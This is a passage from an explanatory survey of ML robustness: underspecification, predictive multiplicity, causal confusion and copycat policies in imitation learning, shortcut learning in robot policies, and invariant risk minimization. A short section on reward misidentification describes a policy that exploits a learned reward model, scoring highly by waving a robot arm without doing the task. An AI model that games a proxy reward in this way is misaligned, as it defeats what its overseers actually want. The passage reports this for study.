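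A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records shows more clearly what the copies had learned. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all had similar i.i.d. scores. They then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors order extra tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them, so the time and the tests both partly reflect hospital routine, like the orders that helped the sepsis model. They don't reflect only routine, since kidney function itself changes over the day.

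Scores fell and varied more. When two versions differed only in their random seed, the changes mostly reversed decisions for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day matched the original i.i.d. score, so the reliance on that feature was avoidable. We would expect this result from underspecification, but not from a structural conflict.

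### Gender stereotypes and genetic scores

Most language systems are trained in two stages, and the random seed can affect the result of both. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure gender stereotypes, they checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

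This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models agreed about equally well with human similarity ratings. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of models. The pretraining seed still had a visible effect after fine-tuning, but there were only five pretraining runs, and the researchers warn that their significance figures for this comparison give only a sense of scale.

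Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the same way scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on its i.i.d. test, but their accuracy on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, varied far more and was almost unrelated to the i.i.d. score. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture. This weakens any comparison of architectures based on one training run of each, including some made with HANS.

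D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among genetic risk scores, which are simple linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. These variants come in highly correlated clusters, so researchers usually keep only one from each cluster. Using data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants. The scores did about equally well on new British participants. On participants the study classed as non-British, they varied widely, and performance on the first group was only weakly related to performance on the second (rank correlation 0.135). The standard method of selecting variants had a slight advantage on the British participants that disappeared on the non-British group.

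All these experiments probably underestimate the problem, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data, and engineers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the optimizer and the batch size.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians studied this abundance of good models well before deep learning. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) explain in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that Breiman was concerned with explanation, because if two equally accurate models attribute an outcome to different variables, neither model alone can establish what caused it. They report that Fisher and colleagues responded by measuring a variable's importance across the whole set of good models.

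That set is now usually called the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues, who call it the ε-level set, define it as

S_ε(h₀) = {h ∈ H : R̂(h) ≤ R̂(h₀) + ε}

Here H is the class of models under consideration, h₀ the baseline model, normally the most accurate one, and R̂ the error rate on the training data. The margin ε is the extra error that counts as negligible. A problem has predictive multiplicity when some model in the set disagrees with h₀ about at least one person in the data. Marx and colleagues measure its severity in two ways:

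ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h ∈ S_ε of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h ∈ S_ε of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the two models disagree and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one good model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developers replaced h₀ with a single good model.

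A small loan example shows the difference. Suppose a bank compares three models on ten past borrowers:

| Borrower | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | repaid | refuse | lend | lend |
| Ben | repaid | lend | refuse | lend |
| Carl | defaulted | refuse | refuse | lend |
| Seven others | various | all correct | all correct | all correct |

Each model makes one mistake in ten predictions, so all are 90 percent accurate. If the bank uses model A, a new applicant with Ana's record gets no loan, but would get one under model B or C. Model B's predictions differ from A's for Ana and Ben, and model C's differ from A's for Ana and Carl. Three of the ten predictions therefore change under at least one other model, so ambiguity is 30 percent. Switching from A to either model changes two predictions, so discrepancy is 20 percent.

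Discrepancy cannot be higher in this example. Two models can disagree about a person only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most 2R̂(h₀) + ε in general, so the limit is lower when the models are more accurate.

### Predicting rearrest

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in models that predicted from 18 features whether a criminal defendant in the United States would be arrested again, using data collected by the news organization ProPublica. The best linear model had a training error of 32.7 percent. Among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate, one gave a different prediction for 17 percent of the defendants. Ambiguity was 44 percent, meaning that the choice among these models could reverse the prediction for that share of defendants.

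To calculate ambiguity exactly, the researchers found, for each defendant, the most accurate linear model that reversed the baseline's prediction, then checked whether its error was within the margin. A rougher method, comparing 1,100 models made by standard software with different settings, gave an ambiguity of only 10 percent. This supports the suspicion that experiments that vary the random seed miss much of the Rashomon set.

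Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. It can also differ between groups. In data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9 percent for African-American defendants and 37.2 percent for white defendants.

### Arbitrary decisions or room to choose

When equally accurate models disagree about a defendant, accuracy cannot justify preferring one prediction. An explanation of the chosen model's prediction may sound convincing even though another model would support the opposite conclusion. Marx and colleagues argue that developers should report multiplicity alongside test error. They also argue that the people affected should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest its predictions. Developers might also give those people the more favorable prediction or decide not to use a model.

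Another option is to make no prediction about anyone on whom the good models disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the share of people without a prediction would then equal the ambiguity. That share would be 44 percent for the ProPublica data, which may be a good reason not to automate the decision. The paper also extends both measures to numerical risk scores by counting a conflict when two models' estimates differ by at least a chosen amount.

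But having many good models also lets developers choose one for its other merits. The BERT models with weak gender correlations were about as accurate as those with strong ones, so a developer who tested for stereotypes could avoid the worst models with little or no loss of accuracy. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also lost little accuracy, and it let doctors find the asthma error. Marx and colleagues also support choosing by a secondary goal, provided it is a real goal and not just a way to break ties. They cite work by Semenova and Rudin that uses the size of the Rashomon set to identify problems on which simple models do well.

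A secondary goal may still leave many candidate models. When Marx and colleagues searched the ProPublica models for the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others, 102 models came within one percent of the best result. Fairness between groups also doesn't determine what should happen to a particular person. The charge of arbitrariness therefore remains partly valid even against a careful developer, and is strongest against one who trains a single model and never looks for alternatives.

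Some of the conflict comes from weak prediction. When a model is wrong about a third of defendants, similarly accurate models can disagree with it in many cases. At an error rate of 5 percent and the same margin, discrepancy could not exceed 11 percent.

### Deep networks and language models

It is less clear whether larger networks have less multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that networks with lower test error should disagree less, but that a theoretical result by Black and colleagues implies more disagreement when the added accuracy comes from a more complex model. The paper compared deep networks of different capacities and found that overall performance stayed stable while the affected examples changed. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, copies of the larger and more accurate BiT disagreed less often than copies of ResNet-50, but the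 BiT copies had also shared their first round of training.

Agreement among the networks is limited evidence that a prediction is correct, because they may all make the same mistake. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* treats such errors as a separate category that comparing models cannot detect. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that they can do so by measuring how much good models disagree about a person. High disagreement would be a useful warning, but because models can share errors, low disagreement would not guarantee a correct prediction.

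For language models, the prompt is another arbitrary choice. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) discusses consistency and correctness in terms of "prompt multiplicity". Two wordings of an instruction could score equally well on a benchmark and still produce different answers to particular questions, as can two models trained from different random seeds. This source of variation differs from the one D'Amour and colleagues studied because the model's weights stay the same. It is also much cheaper to test because it doesn't require retraining, and few organizations could afford to train a current large model dozens of times.

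### Training models to disagree

Changing the random seed is a poor way to find alternative models when simplicity bias leads every copy to the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train models to disagree. Their method, DivDis, uses a network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, that each make a prediction. It needs labeled training data and unlabeled examples from the setting where people will use the model.

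Suppose the labeled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while some unlabeled ones show cows in a desert. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

(each head's error on labeled photographs) + λ₁ × (dependence between heads on unlabeled photographs) + λ₂ × (penalty for an implausible mix of answers)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. Dependence here means mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse every answer. The last term stops a head from giving nearly all the unlabeled photographs the same label.

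One head may then learn to rely on the animal and the other on the background. A person labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets more of them right. A single photograph of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the landbird and waterbird pictures after removing every training image in which bird and background did not match. On the group of test images where each method did worst, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble, which combines several independently trained models. Using the extra labels to choose the better of two ordinary models gave only 36.0 percent, because both had learned the background. On the stacked digits and photographs, DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy, while standard training did no better than guessing.

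DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with 55.0 percent accuracy on the worst-off group. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 81.1 percent when researchers tuned it using group labels, but only 40.6 percent when they tuned it by average accuracy. DivDis scored the same either way, so its advantage on CelebA is that it doesn't need group labels for tuning.

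Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another instead. In their method, D-BAT, the first model trains normally. The second learns the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled data from outside the training distribution. For two classes, the penalty on an example is

−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0))

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log(0.18), or about 1.7. If the second model lowers its probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.2.

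D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 percent on tumor images from a new hospital, and from 86.0 to 88.7 percent on the bird pictures. On photographs of household objects, its best single model did not beat standard training by more than the margin of error. On the stacked images, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 73.3 percent when the unlabeled data came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0 percent when they showed other objects, such as frogs and cats, in place of the cars and trucks.

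Both methods need unlabeled data in which the competing features do not always occur together. If every unlabeled cow also stands on grass, training the models to disagree does not teach them to separate the animal from the background. Pagliardini and colleagues add that badly chosen data can create a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second model can keep using the old feature on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabeled ones.

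## Causal confusion in imitation learning

Unlike a classifier's answers, which have no effect on the next photograph it receives, a driving program's decisions affect what the camera shows a moment later. Through this feedback, a correlation that was harmless in training can cause a failure on the road.

### Learning by copying

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, treats this as ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a state Xₜ, meaning everything the program can observe at time t, with the action Aₜ that the expert then took. Training on these pairs produces a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The i.i.d. test measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in held-out recordings.

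The recordings contain only states that the expert's own driving led to. Once the policy is in control, its actions determine which states come next, so it creates its own distribution shift. If it drifts toward the edge of the lane, the next image may be unlike anything in the recordings, and its next mistake may be worse. DAgger, a standard remedy, runs the policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the correct actions, and adds these examples to the training data, so it works only if an expert is available to provide the labels.

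### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of how this shift affects spurious features. Two hypothetical networks learn from the same driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. The light is an effect of braking, much as the test orders in the sepsis records were an effect of a doctor's suspicion.

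A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, shows why the light predicts braking without causing it:

(Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) → every variable in Xₜ

some of the variables in Xₜ → Aₜ

The previous state and action are a confounder because they influence both the light and what the driver responds to. If a pedestrian in the road made the driver brake a moment ago, the light is on and the pedestrian is usually still there. The light and the next braking action therefore occur together in the recordings, although neither causes the other.

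Behavioral cloning estimates p(Aₜ | Xₜ), the probability of the expert's action given the state the expert was in. A policy whose own actions affect which states it reaches needs p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the probability of the expert's action if someone set the state from outside. In the causal graph, do(Xₜ) deletes every arrow into Xₜ. Switching on the brake light by hand would not make the driver brake, so p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)) does not depend on the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get this probability right only by using the correct graph.

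### When more information makes driving worse

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" produced the failure by adding the expert's previous action to the state in two standard control problems, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, where a small number on the screen showed the action. Comparison policies saw the ordinary screen, or random noise in place of the action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies' rewards approached the expert's, while the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison policy but played worse.

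The same pattern appears in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in 2019 by training networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. One network saw where the car had recently been and the other did not:

| | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
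| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the expert, so lower is better. It normally cannot fall below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm, which gives the same ranking. The network with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far.

Drivers mostly continue what they are doing, so a car's recent path helps to predict the driver's next action. When the network is driving, the path results from its own actions, so a network that relies on the path continues its own mistakes. The driving data don't rule out another explanation, which is that a longer input gives a network more ways to encounter something unfamiliar. The control tests are better evidence because the policies differed only in whether they saw the previous action.

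### Searching for the right graph

Each variable in the state either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, so n variables allow 2ⁿ possible graphs. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose writes each graph as a string G of ones and zeros and trains one network to act as the policy for all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each variable by its entry in G, which sets the variables that the graph excludes to zero. Training draws G at random, so the network learns to act on every subset of the variables.

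The second stage is an experiment, because recordings alone are not enough to identify the right subset. If an expert is available, the researchers ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies' actions differ most. Otherwise, they run policies with different graphs and record each one's total reward. In both cases they fit a linear model, in which each variable raises or lowers a graph's score by a fixed amount. Thirty variables allow about a billion graphs, but the linear model has only about thirty numbers to estimate.

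On the two control problems, tens of trial runs brought the reward close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action, and the method identified the true causes. It also recovered most or all of the lost reward in the Atari games. But the method needs variables that each describe one thing, and images do not come in that form. Each Atari screen had to be compressed into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance even without the planted cue. Deliberately mixing the MountainCar variables together lowered the reward after expert queries from −140 to −165. In the Atari games, expert queries did not help at all, apparently because agreeing with the expert was a poor guide to reward. Trial runs have a different drawback outside a game, because they require letting bad policies control a real vehicle.

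### The copycat problem

All of these tests added the same misleading variable, the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is also the usual misleading variable in practice, and calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. It arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action, for example by comparing two video frames.

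Suppose a driver's action changes in 50 of 1,000 frames. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right in the other 950 and scores 95 percent, but it is wrong every time the driver responds to something new. On the road it does even worse, because the last action is now its own:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | red | red | green | green | green |
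| Expert | brake | brake | drive | drive | drive |
| Copying, tested on the recording | brake | brake | brake | drive | drive |
| Copying, in control of the car | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake |

When a policy wrongly repeats the previous action on recorded data, the error lasts only one frame, because the next frame's previous action is the expert's. When the policy is driving, the previous action is its own, so a stopped car never moves.

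Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities, so that a policy needed two frames to infer them, and trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The larger this difference, the less reward the policy tended to earn. A robot that has fallen over is also easy to predict, so the predictability could partly be a result of failure rather than its cause. Some failures were obvious, such as simulated cheetahs that never started to move.

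Codevilla and colleagues found causal confusion in realistic simulated driving in 2019. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, used the recordings and baseline network from that study and saw cars stop for an obstacle and never restart. To test whether the network was copying the car's previous actions, they took moments when it would have kept driving and replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which made the moving car appear to be standing still. The network then stopped the car in 40.88 percent of cases, although nothing ahead required it to.

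Even so, this network drove much better than one that saw only the current frame. The researchers had withheld the car's speed, so a single frame gave too little information. A policy can therefore benefit from its history and still have the copycat problem, so comparing results with and without the history does not reliably test for the problem.

### Hiding the previous action

A good remedy would keep the history's information about speed and hidden objects while discouraging the policy from copying the previous action. Wen and colleagues train an encoder to compress the frames into a representation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from this representation, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so it can infer what the two actions have in common without the representation,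 and the encoder gains nothing by erasing information that the policy needs.

In the Hopper task, adding the adversary increased the error in predicting the expert's actions about tenfold, yet the average reward rose from 293 to 683. Anyone choosing between the two policies by their i.i.d. scores would have picked the worse one. A further penalty on the amount of information in the representation raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The graph search, with 100 trial runs, did worse than plain cloning in all four tasks where it could run. Wen and colleagues concede that their own method helped little when the input consisted of images.

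Chuang and colleagues designed their method for images. A memory network watches the history and learns to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, so it has to notice the events that make a driver do something different. A policy network then chooses the action from the current frame and the memory network's features. The policy's errors do not affect the memory network during training, so they cannot turn it back into a record of past actions. These are the numbers of successful drives in dense simulated traffic, over 25 routes in four kinds of weather:

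| Method | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Frame history, plain cloning | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Wen and colleagues' adversary | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| DAgger with 150,000 expert queries | 42.7 ± 5.7 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 ± 2.3 |

Much of the gain seems to come from keeping the two networks separate, and the prediction target may not be the main reason for it. When the researchers trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should encourage copying, the policy still completed 47.0 ± 5.1 drives.

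Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) object in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that researchers usually test such remedies on recordings where the past largely determines the future. They used traffic recorded by the company Waymo to build a benchmark that pairs the same second of past motion with different destinations, such as one after a left turn or one straight ahead, so continuing the past motion cannot be right for all of them. A planner trained by imitation reached 51.0 percent of the original destinations but only 20.6 percent of those in the new benchmark. Its success rate on the new benchmark rose to 30.8 percent when the researchers always followed the proposed path that came nearest the goal, and to 49.6 percent when they combined the planner with reinforcement learning.

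The combined planner received the destination as an input and the original did not, so this does not show that reinforcement learning stopped the copying. With the combined planner, the share of runs in which the car got stuck fell from 44.7 to 1.3 percent, but collisions rose from 15.6 to 22.3 percent and departures from the road rose from 8.9 to 26.8 percent.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

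A model can also fail after learning the recordings perfectly. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes this problem in sequence models, which learn to continue a record of actions and observations and then generate their own actions.

Suppose an expert knows which of two doors hides a prize and points to the correct door 90 percent of the time. A model that learns from the recordings does not know where the prize is, but it correctly learns that the expert's choice is evidence:

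P(prize left | expert points left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model is in control and points left at random. Its guess carries no information about where the prize is, so P(prize left | do(point left)) is still 0.5. But the guess is recorded in the same form as an expert's choice, and the model continues as if the probability were 0.9. If it points left again before seeing the result, and treats this as a second independent choice by the expert, its odds for left rise from 9:1 to 81:1, a probability of about 0.99 based only on its own guesses.

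Ortega and colleagues call such errors auto-suggestive delusions. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that only observations change its beliefs. A model can learn to do this if its training includes the right responses to its own actions, which is the kind of correction DAgger collects.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A system can also learn what people want instead of copying what they do. Reward models, introduced earlier as judges of a language model's answers, can also score recorded attempts at a physical task. If R is the total reward for an attempt, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

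P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A policy trained to maximize a reward function can go wrong if the function rewards something that only correlates with what people value, such as the length of an answer. Tien and colleagues studied this failure in 2023 and called it reward misidentification.

Suppose people compare a robot arm's attempts to put a cup on a shelf. Successful attempts involve more movement, so the reward model learns to give 2 points for a cup on the shelf and 0.5 for each meter the arm moves. A success with 2 meters of movement scores 3 and a failure with 1 meter scores 0.5, so the model ranks the recorded attempts correctly. But a policy that waves the arm for 10 meters without touching the cup scores 5.

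Tien and colleagues found that reward models with very low test error could still produce poor behavior in simulated tasks when a policy maximized them. Irrelevant features, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the state made the problem worse. As with the copycat policies, the learner causes the distribution shift, in this case by moving toward behavior that the reward model scores highly.

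### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many recent robot policies start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and learn to output movements. Such a policy receives camera images and an instruction like "open the drawer", but may act on the images alone. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows why ignoring the instruction can raise the training loss very little.

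Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The entropy H(a|v,ℓ) measures the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows both the image and the instruction, and it is the lowest average loss a policy can reach. A policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than H(a|v). The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action. This equals the information that the action adds about the instruction, so

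H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The last step holds because H(ℓ|v,a) cannot be negative. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the loss by at most H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If two instructions are equally likely in a scene, this limit is 1 bit. If the scene makes one of them 99 percent likely, the limit is only about 0.08 bits. Robot data are often close to the second case, because a recording contains many frames but a single instruction, and people seldom record different instructions in the same setting.

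This error differs from causal confusion proper. The instruction did cause the demonstrator's action, but the policy fails to use it. The camera angle or background can replace the instruction because of how people collected the data, whereas the brake light came on because the driver braked. De Haan and colleagues define causal confusion as failure that occurs because the policy misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions, which is broad enough to cover both errors. But the robot's error needs no feedback, and an experimenter can expose it in the first frame by giving a different instruction. It is more like the error of the agent that searched the web because of a label on the question.

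In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the error in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. In simulation, they told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the collection. Each part has its own scenes and camera positions, so the image reveals which part a recording belongs to and therefore which tasks are likely.

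They measure the correlation between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the correlation falls to one-third. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty, however, so variety within each dataset only dilutes the shortcut. To break it, the datasets have to overlap.

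A test with a real robot arm supports this. Xing and colleagues trained π₀, a policy that had already learned from large robot datasets, on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. They then swapped the viewpoints:

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed from both | 0 | 0.75 |
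| Plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helped with the first two, although the researchers never filmed those two from the other side. More variety can also do harm. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in a simulated test, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint, success on unfamiliar combinations fell to zero.

The network, as well as the data, affects whether a policy learns to ignore language. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoint conflicted with the instruction, π₀ often followed the viewpoint, but the much smaller SmolVLA never did. Giving SmolVLA a different vision-language model generally made it worse, even when the replacement had better benchmark scores. These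 results weaken the conclusion of Xu and colleagues that training ends in a policy that ignores language, although their inequality does show that a policy loses little by taking this shortcut.

To locate the shortcut inside the networks, Gerigk and colleagues blocked one kind of input at a time from reaching the part that computes the action. In every network they examined this way, images pulled the computation toward the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back toward the right task in later layers, but in the networks prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or reversed. Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the adversary of Wen and colleagues. They train an extra classifier to predict the task from the visual features, and train the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the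 task. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots.

Xu and colleagues propose training in two stages. The first trains a policy to act from images alone, and the second freezes it and adds the instruction through a small extra network. The instruction can still lower the loss by no more than H(ℓ|v), but the policy already has its visual skills, so it has less to learn from images in the second stage. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, trains the whole policy in the second stage. On a pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56 to 84 percent.

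Success rates were much lower on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that either swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in a familiar scene. The policies π₀ and OpenVLA failed every task. A newer version of π₀ averaged 11 percent, but never exceeded 1 percent when the instruction named a different object. The best version of APT averaged 27 percent.

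## Causal direction and invariance across environments

The brake light misled an imitator because it was an effect of braking. Causal direction also matters for a model that only makes predictions, because it affects which parts of the data are likely to stay the same in a new hospital or on a new website.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

Prediction is causal when the input causes the label. A reader judges whether a product review is favorable by reading it, so predicting that judgment from the text is causal. Prediction is anticausal when the label causes the input. Pneumonia causes shadows on a chest X-ray, so detecting pneumonia from the image is anticausal. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2012 paper.

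There are two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

A new website may carry different reviews, which changes P(X). If its readers judge any given text as other readers do, P(Y|X) stays fixed. A new hospital may have more pneumonia patients, which changes P(Y), but the disease still produces the same shadows, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. In that case P(Y|X) has to change. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of the others. At the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' X-ray collections (34 percent at Mount Sinai, 1 percent at the NIH), the probability of pneumonia given the shadow is

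Mount Sinai: (0.34 × 0.9) / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1) = 0.82

NIH: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.08

Many methods for making a model robust require something about its features or predictions to be the same in every environment, meaning every source of data for the task, such as one hospital among many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, distinguish three such requirements. The right choice depends on the causal direction, as we can see by checking which of them a predictor that uses only core features would meet:

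| What must be the same everywhere | Causal task, P(X) shifts | Anticausal task, P(Y) shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution of predictions | usually violated | usually violated |
| The distribution of predictions for each label | usually violated | met |
| The probability of each label given the prediction | met | usually violated |

In the hospital example, a reliable detector should report pneumonia more often where pneumonia is more common, so a method that enforces the first requirement would penalize the detector for doing so. If the label is equally common in every environment, a reliable anticausal predictor meets all three requirements.

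People can disagree about the causal direction of a task. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) reports Schölkopf's view that recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention causes the shape on the page. A character in the paper's closing dialogue replies that most image classification is causal, because a person looks at the picture and then assigns the label. In the first view the label is what the writer meant, and in the second it is what the annotator saw. If annotators everywhere label the same picture in the same way, P(Y|X) hardly changes, and standard training has a good chance of working. An X-ray labeled from a later biopsy is different because its label doesn't come from the image.

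### A three-variable example

Many tasks mix causes and effects of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example with one of each:

X₁ = noise with variance s²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Suppose s² is 1 in one environment and 4 in another, and we fit a linear regression to predict Y. The coefficient on X₂ alone is its covariance with Y, 2s², divided by its variance, 2s² + 1. These are the coefficients for each choice of inputs:

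| Inputs | Formula | s² = 1 | s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 2s²/(2s² + 1) | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Both | 1/(s² + 1) on X₁, s²/(s² + 1) on X₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both environments. Standard training on the pooled data would still use X₂, because it reduces the error. When s² is 4, the mean squared error is 4 with X₁ alone and 0.8 with both inputs. But if somebody sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, the predictor with a coefficient of 4/5 on X₂ is wrong by about 800,000.

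### Searching for invariant causes

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this observation into a method called invariant causal prediction. It fits a regression on each subset of the inputs and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in every environment. It reports as causes only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. If two environments differed in the noise of X₁ and X₂ but not in the noise of Y, only the subset containing X₁ alone would pass.

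But in the example above, the noise of Y also changes, so even the regression on X₁ has larger errors in one environment and fails the test. Arjovsky and colleagues also object that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that the method assumes the inputs are meaningful variables with causal relations among them. Pixels don't meet this assumption, since one pixel does not cause another.

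### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the features instead of choosing among given ones. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), a network Φ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier w makes a prediction from it. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. The ideal objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

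The sum rewards accuracy, and the constraint requires the same classifier to be optimal for this representation in every environment. In the example, a representation that keeps only X₂ violates this constraint because the best coefficient is 2/3 in one environment and 8/9 in the other.

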